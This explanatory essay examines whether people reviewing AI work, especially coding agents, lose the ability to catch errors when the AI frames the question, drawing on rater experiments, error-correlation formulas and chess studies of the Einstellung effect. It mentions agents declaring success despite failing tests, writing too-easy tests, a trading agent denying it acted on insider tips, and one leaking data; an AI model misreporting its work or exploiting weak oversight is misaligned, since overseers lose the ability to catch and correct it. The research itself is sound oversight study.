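# Can human overseers stay independent of the AI framings they work with?

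## What an AI framing is and why oversight depends on it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. As AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, the people who check their work rely more and more on AI to explain it. It is an open question whether they can still find the mistakes that the explanation leaves out.

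In a typical case, an engineer asks a coding agent (an AI system that plans a task, edits files and runs programs by itself) to let customers of an online shop save more than one delivery address. Half an hour later, the agent returns several hundred lines of changed code. Before opening the code, the engineer reads the agent's summary of the change, its list of the steps it took and the tests that passed, and its suggestions of a few places to check.

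The agent has supplied four things here. It stated the question, which is whether a customer can add, edit and choose an address. It Divided that question into parts covering the database, the form and the checkout page. It produced the evidence, mostly tests it wrote itself. Finally, it gave a verdict that the change works and is ready for use.

An error can occur in any of the four, and it tends to be harder to notice the earlier it comes. If the agent declares success although a test failed, the test results show it. If the tests are too easy, the engineer has to read them to notice. If the list of parts omits the invoicing program, which can still handle only one address per customer, nothing on the list looks wrong, and the engineer has to think of invoicing unprompted. If the shop has a legal duty to delete old addresses and the new code keeps them, the question was too narrow from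 the start, and the engineer could find every answer to it correct and still miss the problem.

A framing sets out what the question is, which parts it has and what counts as evidence, before anyone answers it. A verdict is an answer given within that framing, though the two often arrive in the same message. Decomposition means splitting a problem into subtasks, answering them separately and combining the answers. An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI's output or behaviour is correct and safe; workplaces and experiments usually call them reviewers or raters. Overseers may also take over when a system fails, but detecting errors is the part of their job most exposed to framing because, as Gaube and colleagues note, nobody can intervene without first recognising that something needs action. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are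 responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### How decomposition became a tool of oversight

An AI may organise the review of AI work because some of that work is too long or too specialised for any one person to judge. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduces such a method, called iterated amplification, based on decomposition. It starts with a person and an AI system that at first answers at random. Given a hard question, the person picks a smaller question that would help, has a copy of the AI answer it, repeats this a few times, and then uses the results to answer the original question. The AI trains on these final answers and becomes a slightly better assistant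 for the next round. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, for example, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and each of these questions can be split further.

This scheme has no outside score for a good answer. The goal exists only in how the person coordinates the copies, which includes deciding which subquestions to ask, which risks are acceptable, and how to weigh one benefit against another. Human judgement therefore enters through choosing the subquestions and combining their answers. Christiano and colleagues remark in a parenthesis that people might let a sufficiently sophisticated AI choose even the subquestions. Their experiments could not show how that would go, because a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human and the five tasks were small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They say the results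 do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a related scheme, recursive reward modelling. A reward model is a program that uses a person's feedback to learn what they want, then scores an AI in training. Where the person cannot rate the work directly, AI systems trained earlier on simpler tasks help with the rating. If the goal is an AI that writes fantasy novels, the helpers would summarise the plot, check the spelling and report on how the characters develop, and the person would judge the novel using those reports. The paper acknowledges a weak point, which is that the breakdown of the evaluation "needs to be exhaustive", because the new AI might push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. It suggests that one AI propose the breakdown and a second AI criticise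 it for what it omits. That may work, but AIs would then both produce the breakdown and check it, and the paper predicts that the person's share of the evaluation will shrink with every round.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition with human raters in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A fixed rule cut each book into chunks. A language model summarised the chunks, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Raters compared summaries at each level, but judged them only against the text the model had received at that level. Above the first level, that text consisted of earlier summaries. The researchers estimated that having people read every book in full would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

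For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of the whole book. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, though the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book scores were also significantly lower than the scores for any of the separate subtasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate as the system combines summaries of parts into a summary of the whole. Someone who saw only the subtask ratings would therefore have overestimated the system.

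In one of their examples, from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which had only that passage, described a marriage proposal. A rater who compared the summary with the same passage would have had little reason to object. A theme can also disappear without any single summary being wrong, if the book builds up love or resentment through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

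A person who sees the parts can judge the whole only if the list of parts is complete and everything that matters about the whole shows up in at least one part. In the book study, a fixed rule divided the text, so the model did not choose the parts. When an AI chooses them, the completeness of the list also depends on the AI.

AI help may still be good for oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes. People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and results from four participants for each of two tasks. Humans also controlled much of the framing. The exam set the question, and the participants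 decided what to ask the assistant, in what order, and when to ask again to check its consistency.

### Why the overseer has to be able to disagree

A check adds information only if the checker can be right where the AI is wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program and ten of them are faulty. A reviewer who always accepts the agent's summary approves all 100, so the company learns nothing about which ones are faulty. Another reviewer who finds four of the ten can be useful even if she is a weaker programmer than the agent, as long as her false alarms don't do more harm than the four faults would have. The relevant measure is her correction rate, which is how often she is right on the items the agent got wrong, and her overall accuracy is a poor substitute for it.

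An overseer can use AI and still be independent in this sense. An engineer who reads the agent's summary and then asks about invoicing has used the agent's material and kept her own view of the problem. The danger is in relying on the agent that wrote the code for the list of possible faults, since something it overlooked while writing the code is likely to be missing from its summary too.

The agent's checklist may, however, be better than the reviewer's own. If it contains cases that a tired person would forget, reviewers will catch more errors with the list than without it. Only testing can show whether the gain on listed items outweighs the loss on unlisted ones, and the answer probably differs between routine and unfamiliar changes.

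### How much review already runs through AI-made material

This has gone furthest in software. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, the site's AI assistant accounted for more than one in five code reviews there, after tenfold growth since April 2025. These figures don't show what people do with the AI reviews.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Several judged the finished work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Participants also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's account of its own changes. One had the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large change, and used it to check whether the key components were in place.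 In each case the developer was looking at something other than the code, usually something the agent had made.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the same company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the study shows that these habits exist but not how widespread they are. Some participants worked differently. One read and approved every line. Others split the task themselves and argued with the agent over its plan before it wrote any code, so the framing was partly theirs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later interview study with software practitioners, found that some followed an agent's work by reading the reasoning it displayed, though several skipped that reasoning or gave up on it because there was too much.

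Vendor figures suggest that people take plans more seriously than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for one action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Since August 2026, an automated check has decided on single actions by default for many subscribers, so they mainly see the plan and the finished result. At Nuro, one of the customers in the post, agents run overnight and engineers review the completed code changes in the morning. The 39% rejection rate shows that users do object to plans, but not whether they object to what a plan omits, because a user can also reject a plan for being too long or for choosing the wrong tool.

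The evidence people review is also changing. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that when developers hand an agent a bounded task, verification shifts from them to evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps to reproduce a result. Sometimes the evidence is a review by the agent. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* has the agent review code changes for him, then goes through each review himself.

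### Two questions that need different evidence

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage goes beyond a single review because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents get fewer occasions to look for evidence and practise the underlying skill, so they become worse at supervising. They also describe a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. A tired overseer who approves quickly therefore rewards plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident, which make the next approval even quicker.

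Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on earlier research into automation and AI use, and presents the loop as a possibility. It also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, the paper argues, whereas users of an agent are expected to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This is a good reason to think that adapting to agents will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

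Some of the proposed remedies are meant to keep overseers engaged in the moment, and others to preserve their skills over time. Concerns about framing divide the same way. An AI's framing may hide errors while the overseer has it in view. After long use, it may also keep shaping the overseer's judgement even on work done without the AI, an effect called carry-over.

An experiment can address the first question in an afternoon. Researchers plant known errors in a piece of work, show the AI's breakdown to only some of the reviewers, and count the errors each group finds. The second question takes longer to answer, and a decline over time would not settle it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.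 Tiredness or routine could explain that drop without any change in how the testers saw the problem, and rest might reverse it. To detect carry-over, researchers have to take the AI away, preferably after weeks or months of use, and compare those people with others who did the same work without it. The two questions may have different answers. A reviewer might miss what an AI summary omits today but judge well without one tomorrow. Another might catch plenty of errors while using the AI but slowly lose the ability to set up the problem alone.

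## How to measure an overseer's independence

In the earlier example, ten of the coding agent's 100 changes were faulty, so a reviewer who approves all 100 is right about 90 of them. A colleague who rejects eight of the faulty changes, but also eight sound ones, is right about 90 too (82 sound and eight faulty). The two reviewers are equally accurate, but only the colleague caught faults the agent missed.

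Agreement with the agent is no better as a measure. The colleague approved 84 of the 100 changes, an agreement rate of 84%. Someone who rejected 16 sound changes and approved all ten faulty ones would have the same rate without catching any faults.

To tell these reviewers apart, a researcher has to sort the items by whether the AI was right and score each person separately on the two groups. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, reports that adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The improvement came from people following correct advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

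### Opportunity, risk and the correction rate

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for this sorting. For each item, A is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong, and H is the same for the human. P stands for a share of items, and the vertical bar means "among items where".

- Opportunity = P(H=1, A=0), the share of all items on which the human is right and the AI wrong.
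- Risk = P(H=0, A=1), the share on which the human is wrong and the AI right.
- Correction rate, q0 = P(H=1 | A=0), the human's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong.
- q1 = P(H=1 | A=1), the human's accuracy on the items the AI got right.

Opportunity equals the AI's error rate times q0, so it shrinks as the AI improves, even if the overseer remains just as good at catching errors. This makes q0 the better figure for comparing overseers or kinds of help.

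q0 is easy to inflate, though, so it should be considered together with q1. An overseer who contradicts the AI on every yes-or-no question has a q0 of 100% and a q1 of zero, and one who flips a coin scores about 50% on both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly concludes that tests of how well people use AI should score catching errors together with leaving correct output alone.

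The notation also gives an upper limit on what a human and an AI can achieve by choosing between their answers. A perfect chooser, which Shi and colleagues call an oracle, is right whenever either of them is. Its accuracy exceeds the AI's by the opportunity and the human's by the risk, so its gain over the better of the two is min(opportunity, risk). If the human and the AI are equally accurate but fail on the same items, that gain is zero.

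### What AI help did to 416 raters

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Depending on the item, people decided whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, judged whether an AI's last message was deceptive, inspected an agent's work for suspicious behaviour, answered a factual question or picked the better of two replies. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as the human answer.

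With Top-N assistance, the AI (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) showed its three most likely answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose one. This was designed so that a rater might recognise the right answer even when the AI's top answer was wrong. The interface shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence to discourage raters from simply choosing its top answer.

With iterative subtask delegation, the AI (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) split the question into subtasks and answered each several times. Where its answers mostly agreed, it filled in the result as an editable suggestion, and left the other subtasks to the rater. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. Both methods are adapted from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study of mostly general tasks.

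Both kinds of assistance sharply lowered the correction rate but barely changed overall accuracy. Unassisted humans were right on 62.5% of items, against 61.7% with Top-N assistance and 64.5% with subtask delegation. On items that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy dropped from 36.7% to 20.6% with Top-N. On items that Gemini got wrong, it dropped from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation. Human accuracy on items the AI got right (q1) rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and by 11.5 with delegation, which offset these drops in the overall averages.

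The robot tasks show where AI assistance could make oversight worse. Unassisted humans judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly. Their accuracy fell to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with delegation, although it rose on safe plans. Humans were better than the AI at recognizing unsafe tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved. They correctly refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that humans accepted.

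Raters seldom used the chances the two methods gave them to correct the AI. In Top-N, the list sometimes included the right answer when the AI favoured a different one. Among raters who picked from the list in those cases, only 11% chose the right answer on the deception items and 16% on the items about paired replies, even though the screen didn't show which answer the AI favoured. Delegation was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. On the dataset of cultural questions, though, the AI had already answered 96% of subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blank subtask, so raters in those sessions were reviewing answers to questions the AI had also written.

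In one item, a user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art, and raters must choose the better of two replies. The first reply engages with the point and ends with a question, while the second opens with generic reassurance. All three unassisted raters chose the first, which matched the answer key. The assisted raters used a delegation interface that asked which reply offered more empathetic and detailed validation, whether the two shared the same text in the middle and at the end, and which was better overall. The answers were already filled in and favoured the second reply, and all three assisted raters chose it. They took between 57 and 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the unassisted raters, but spent the extra time on questions that mostly restated the AI's preference.

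Help could also mislead people without making them copy the AI. On one question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed only subtasks. Each rater started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

### The loss per 100 items

Sonnet is right on 65.3 of every 100 items and wrong on the other 34.7. Unassisted humans are right on 62.5, including 12.7 that Sonnet gets wrong. The rest follows by subtraction:

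1. Both are right on 62.5 − 12.7 = 49.8 items.
2. Only Sonnet is right on 65.3 − 49.8 = 15.5, which is the risk.
3. Both are wrong on 34.7 − 12.7 = 22.0.
4. A perfect chooser is right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0, a gain of 12.7 over Sonnet, the better single source.

With Top-N help, humans are right on 61.7 of every 100 items, and they correct 20.6% of the 34.7 that Sonnet gets wrong. The opportunity, meaning the items that only humans get right, is now 34.7 × 0.206, or about 7.1. Both are right on 61.7 − 7.1 = 54.6 items, only Sonnet is right on 65.3 − 54.6 = 10.7, and both are wrong on 34.7 − 7.1 = 27.6.

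| Per 100 items | Humans alone | Humans with Top-N |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only the human right (opportunity) | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |
| Human accuracy | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Accuracy of a perfect chooser | 78.0 | 72.4 |

Human accuracy fell by only 0.8 items because people gained 4.8 where Sonnet was already right and lost 5.6 where it was wrong. Someone who already has Sonnet's answers benefits little from the gains, but the losses are Sonnet errors that people no longer catch. Subtask delegation has the same effect, even though human accuracy rose by two points. The opportunity against Gemini, meaning the items people get right and Gemini gets wrong, fell from 13.2 to about 8.0. The best score possible from choosing perfectly between the human and Gemini answers therefore fell from 76.6 to about 71.4.

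*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes how often people follow an AI from how well they tell its right advice from its wrong advice. A rough calculation can do something similar here by comparing the raters' results with blind copying. If the human committees had replaced a random 44% of their answers with Sonnet's, q0 would have fallen as much as it did with Top-N, and q1 would have risen from about 76% to about 87%. With Top-N, q1 reached only about 84%, so the raters did slightly worse than if they had copied blindly. With delegation, the equivalent share is 40%, and q1 was a few points higher than blind copying predicts. Following a more accurate AI may be reasonable for a person who wants the best single answer, but it removes the corrections that make a second judge useful.

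### Choosing between the answers afterwards

A company might accept the lower correction rate if software could pick out the remaining corrections. Shi and colleagues tried this with routers, programs that choose for each item whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Some chose whichever answer came with more confidence. Others used the human's answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used both confidence scores to predict which answer would be right.

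The experiment covered 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, score adjustment, and human-AI pairing. Routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source (human or AI), even when the best routing rule for each combination was picked after seeing the test results.

Routing needs a signal that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the signals were weak. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini, and 64% for agreement within the human committee. Sonnet also gave some wrong answers with full confidence. In 39 cases on unsafe household tasks, it gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, so a router that compared confidence kept that answer even though the human committee was right.

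An item on deception shows how assistance can cancel the benefit of routing a question to a human. A trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then mentions the tips in its report to its manager while denying that it acted on them directly. The answer key counts the report as not deceptive because it discloses the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The raters with Top-N help all answered "deceptive", as Sonnet did, but they were less confident than the unassisted raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send this item to a human, which corrects the answer only if the human is unassisted.

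Across the test items, routing mostly cancelled the benefit of assistance, since the router already chose the AI on 60–70% of items. But some of the harm remained on items the AI got wrong, where the combined answer was 7.2 points less accurate with Top-N raters than with unassisted ones. With delegation, it was 1.7 points less accurate, which could be due to chance.

### Error correlation

Error correlation measures how strongly two judges tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 when their errors overlap no more than by chance, and 1 when they always fail together. In Shi and colleagues' data, it was 0.41 between unassisted humans and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. This helps explain why humans corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, despite being less accurate overall.

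Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects correlation to missed errors. If two judges have error rates p1 and p2 and their errors correlate at r, the share of items on which both are wrong is

p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2)).

The method was applied to two AI models that judge false claims, but it works for any two judges whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose one judge errs on 10% of items and the other on 5%. If their errors are independent, both will err on 0.5% of items, which is the product of the two rates. This overlap can rise to 5% if the first judge also makes every error the second one makes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, the overlap is about 3.2%, roughly six times the rate for independent errors.

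The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation from how often two judges are wrong on the same item. In the table above, unassisted humans and Sonnet are both wrong on 22.0 items per 100, where chance would give 13.0. That implies a correlation of about 0.39, close to the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues report for the test items. With Top-N, both are wrong on 27.6 items per 100, where chance would give 13.3, which implies a correlation of about 0.62. By this estimate, people who used Sonnet's help shared its errors about as much as Gemini did.

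A second formula translates correlation into a number of judges. If every pair among n judges correlates at r, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes it from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling and applies it to nine AI models. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such models could never bring it above 1/r, or about 2.6. For two judges, the formula gives 1.42 for an unassisted human committee and a model, 1.25 for Sonnet and Gemini, and about 1.23 for Sonnet and a committee with its Top-N help. These are approximations, because the formula assumes equal correlations and ignores that some judges are more accurate than others.

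How much errors overlap depends on the task. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among more accurate models. People may therefore remain useful because their errors differ from the models', even after they become the weaker judges.

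A high correlation doesn't prove that one judge influenced the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research on software reliability in which programs written independently to the same specification still failed on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The 0.41 correlation comes from people who had no AI assistance in the experiment, so much of it may reflect cases that are hard for both judges. Only the increase with AI assistance suggests influence.

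Overlap can also mislead the overseer herself. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who combines her own evidence with an AI's recommendation. If the two overlap and she treats them as independent, she counts the shared evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. An engineer makes much the same mistake when she forms a view from an agent's summary and then takes the agent's verdict as confirmation.

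### How far the drop can be trusted

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected each condition in a separate study on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned to receive help, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Because of budget limits, Sonnet supplied all the Top-N help and Gemini all the delegation, so a difference between the methods could come from either the method or the model. Neither method gave participants evidence without a verdict.

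There are two further problems with q0. The researchers sorted items by the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave separately, which were not always the answers raters saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web for their separate answers but not when assisting raters. Top-N help lowered human accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points, so some of the lost corrections there may reflect bad assistance more than raters adopting the models' errors.

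The answer keys also contain mistakes, since the researchers required label accuracy of only 90%. When the key is wrong and the AI is right, a rater who agrees with the AI is scored as failing to correct an AI error. In one case the researchers describe, assisted raters appeared to rely too much on the AI's verdict of "suspicious" until someone read the transcript and found that the agent had leaked data. Mistakes in the keys probably explain part of the fall in q0, though it is hard to say how much.

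The raters were also lay people, paid $15 for a session of about an hour. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven studies of professionals, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. Calculated from the published counts, q0 fell after the advice in six of the seven studies. Differences between groups cannot explain the change, because the same person judged the same case twice. When the AI was wrong about knee scans, radiologists were right in 223 of 306 judgements (73%) before the advice and 203 (66%) after it. When it was wrong about video clips of growths in the bowel, endoscopists were right in 1,494 of 2,865 judgements (52%) before the advice and 1,199 (42%) after it.

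These falls are smaller than the lay raters', perhaps because the clinicians had expertise or because they had committed to an answer first. In the bowel study, overall accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, well above the AI's 73%, so the advice helped overall despite the lost corrections. The exception among the seven studies was one of spinal X-rays, in which q0 rose from 50 of 64 judgements to 55, but it involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

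*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also reports that reviewers gained more by accepting the AI's correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. The reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a court ruling against someone who did not respond to a claim. With AI help, they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

### Measuring independence at work

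Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the items the AI got wrong, so one family of measures is based on whether people change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses relative self-reliance, which is how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. In the knee study, the radiologists did so in 202 of 223 cases, or 91%. But this measure requires a judgement made before the advice, and an overseer who receives the AI's breakdown together with the work hasn't made one. If she doesn't think of a problem because the breakdown left it out, that does not count as a change of mind.

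Planted errors avoid that difficulty, since whoever planted them knows where they are. But a reviewer may be good at spotting errors that a colleague invented and poor at spotting the ones an AI tends to make. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by her miss rate on errors from another source. If she misses 50% of the AI's own errors and 20% of planted ones, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means that her misses coincide with the AI's errors more than chance would predict.

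The agent's own bugs may be harder to find, which would raise the ratio for any reviewer. To check this, a company could take code whose bugs were found only after release, give it to new reviewers, and show the agent's summary to a random half of them. If the reviewers who saw the summary have a higher ratio, the summary caused the difference.

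## How a first solution blocks the search for others

An agent's summary could make a reviewer miss faults by giving her a good answer before she has looked for one herself. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since 1942 under the name Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. A familiar solution that comes to mind first keeps a person from finding a better one. Much of the evidence comes from puzzles and chess, where it is easy to tell which solution is better.

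### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an exact amount of water with three jars of known size. In one problem, which appears in Bilalić and McLeod's *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2014), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Participants solved five introductory problems with this method.

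The next two problems also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. Only the shortcut solves the problem that came after these. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised method leaves 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer.

*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that when the long method and the shortcut both gave the right amount, over 80% of participants missed the shortcut. 64% then failed the problem that needed the shortcut, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped the introductory problems. Many of those who failed said the problem had no solution.

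Anyone who can work out 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 can work out 28 − 3, so the practice must have kept people from finding the simpler solution. More practice may make this worse. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 introductory problems and found that they became steadily less flexible as the number rose, although Luchins had informally reported no such effect. If something similar happens with AI summaries, a developer who has read several hundred good ones may be less likely than a newcomer to notice errors in the next one.

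### Chess players who looked for a better move

Luchins created the habit and tested it in the same session, so his results might not hold for people with years of real experience. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet therefore studied chess players, whose ratings measure their skill precisely. They gave strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the shorter one, with no time limit.

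The familiar solution was a smothered mate in five moves. In this trick, which chess players learn early, White gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square and then mates with a knight. A less familiar mate took only three moves. Players who missed it then got a control position, identical except that a black bishop stood on a different square, which prevented the smothered mate but not the three-move one. The researchers also gave the control position to weaker players, to see how hard the shorter mate was to find when the smothered mate wasn't available.

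Every strong player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All the grandmasters found the three-move mate. Most of the others missed it, although they all found it in the control position.

| Skill level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the shorter mate when smothered mate was possible | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
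| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, each group of experts did about as well as players three standard deviations (600 rating points) weaker did when it was not. A player rated 600 points below an opponent has almost no chance of winning a game against them.

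Players who missed the shorter mate searched for about as long as those who found it, a median of 8 or 9 seconds compared with 7 to 10. All of these searches were short, probably because nothing in a position with a working checkmate suggests that a shorter one exists.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), by the same three researchers, reports where players looked during the search. The researchers tracked the eyes of new groups of Candidate Masters, one with the original position and one with the control. Again, nobody with the original position found the shorter mate, and everybody with the control did. Players with the original position said they were looking for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares used in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. Players with the control position at first divided their attention evenly,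 then settled on the right squares shortly before they announced the answer.

The first group had only five players, and time spent looking at a square is an imperfect guide to thought. A player might return to the same corner of the board because he is stuck there, or because he is working out how a new plan would affect it. Still, the eye movements agree with the players' results, and they suggest that trying to consider alternatives didn't help because the first idea determined where the players looked for them.

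The first idea also kept interfering after it had stopped working. Players who had just failed the original position took 78 seconds to solve the control position, while equally strong players who had never seen the original took 37 seconds. This is a reason to give disputed work to a fresh reviewer, since the first may be slow to see a fault even when the summary no longer hides it.

People also seem to underestimate the effect. When the researchers told players that the three-move mate had been there, one insisted that it must have been a different problem. Twelve other experts saw both solutions and guessed how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They predicted 59% of Candidate Masters and 74% of Masters, but the true figures were 0% and 18%. A manager who reads about a missed bug could likewise wrongly conclude that any competent reviewer would have caught it.

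### How much expertise protects

The grandmasters' success suggests that skill protects against the effect, and a second experiment with more ordinary positions supports this. Players had five minutes to find the best move in each position. On the four harder positions, International Masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Stronger players did better partly because they sometimes saw the best move at once, before the familiar one could interfere. When they didn't see it immediately, the strongest players still found it later in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

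A fifth position was easier, and every Candidate Master solved it. The protection therefore depends more on how hard the better solution is for the person looking than on their general expertise. This is bad news for the oversight of advanced AI, because scalable oversight is meant for work that people struggle to judge. An experienced engineer may be like a grandmaster when reviewing a web form but like a Candidate Master when reviewing a change to a database engine.

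A third experiment showed that people can also keep rejecting an idea after their reason for rejecting it no longer applies. Twelve players who specialised in one line of play saw a position in which the standard plan works, and then one in which a single changed detail ruins it. They solved both. In the third position, the detail was still there, but other changes made the plan good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, found the solution. Most of the others mentioned the plan but dismissed it.

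Something similar could happen when an agent explains why a check is unnecessary. Suppose it tells the engineer that invoicing needs no testing because invoices use only the customer's main address, and she confirms this. If a later change lets customers send invoices to any saved address, the reason no longer holds, but she may still believe that invoicing needs no testing.

### Why nearly right ideas are harder to escape

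The smothered mate was a good solution, but *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested what happens when the familiar idea is a bad one. Seventeen experts and 17 novices, all active players, chose White's best move in several positions. In one position, a familiar-looking attack gave White an advantage, but a stronger move was available elsewhere on the board. In three others, the familiar attack was a blunder.

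Eight experts and eight novices chose the familiar move when it was good but not the best. They kept looking at that corner of the board until they answered, while the nine experts who found the stronger move gradually looked away from it. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it, most novices avoided it, and both groups looked away from that corner.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave players feedback. A player who sees that an attack loses a piece knows he needs another idea, but a player whose attack improves his position has no reason to keep looking. Of the 16 players who chose the inferior move, six wrongly thought it could still lead to checkmate, and the others correctly thought it would strengthen White's position.

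Only one position was of the first kind, so its stronger move may have been harder to see than the others. Avoiding a blunder is also easier than finding the best move. But the feedback explanation also fits the water jars and the smothered mate, because in both the first method produced a correct answer.

If a first solution also blocks the search for others in oversight, people should find plausible framings harder to abandon than bad ones. If the agent's list of parts for the new address feature left out the checkout page, the engineer would notice, lose confidence in the list and make her own. But she would not notice in a quick check if the list left out only invoicing. She would therefore be least likely to correct a framing that is almost right.

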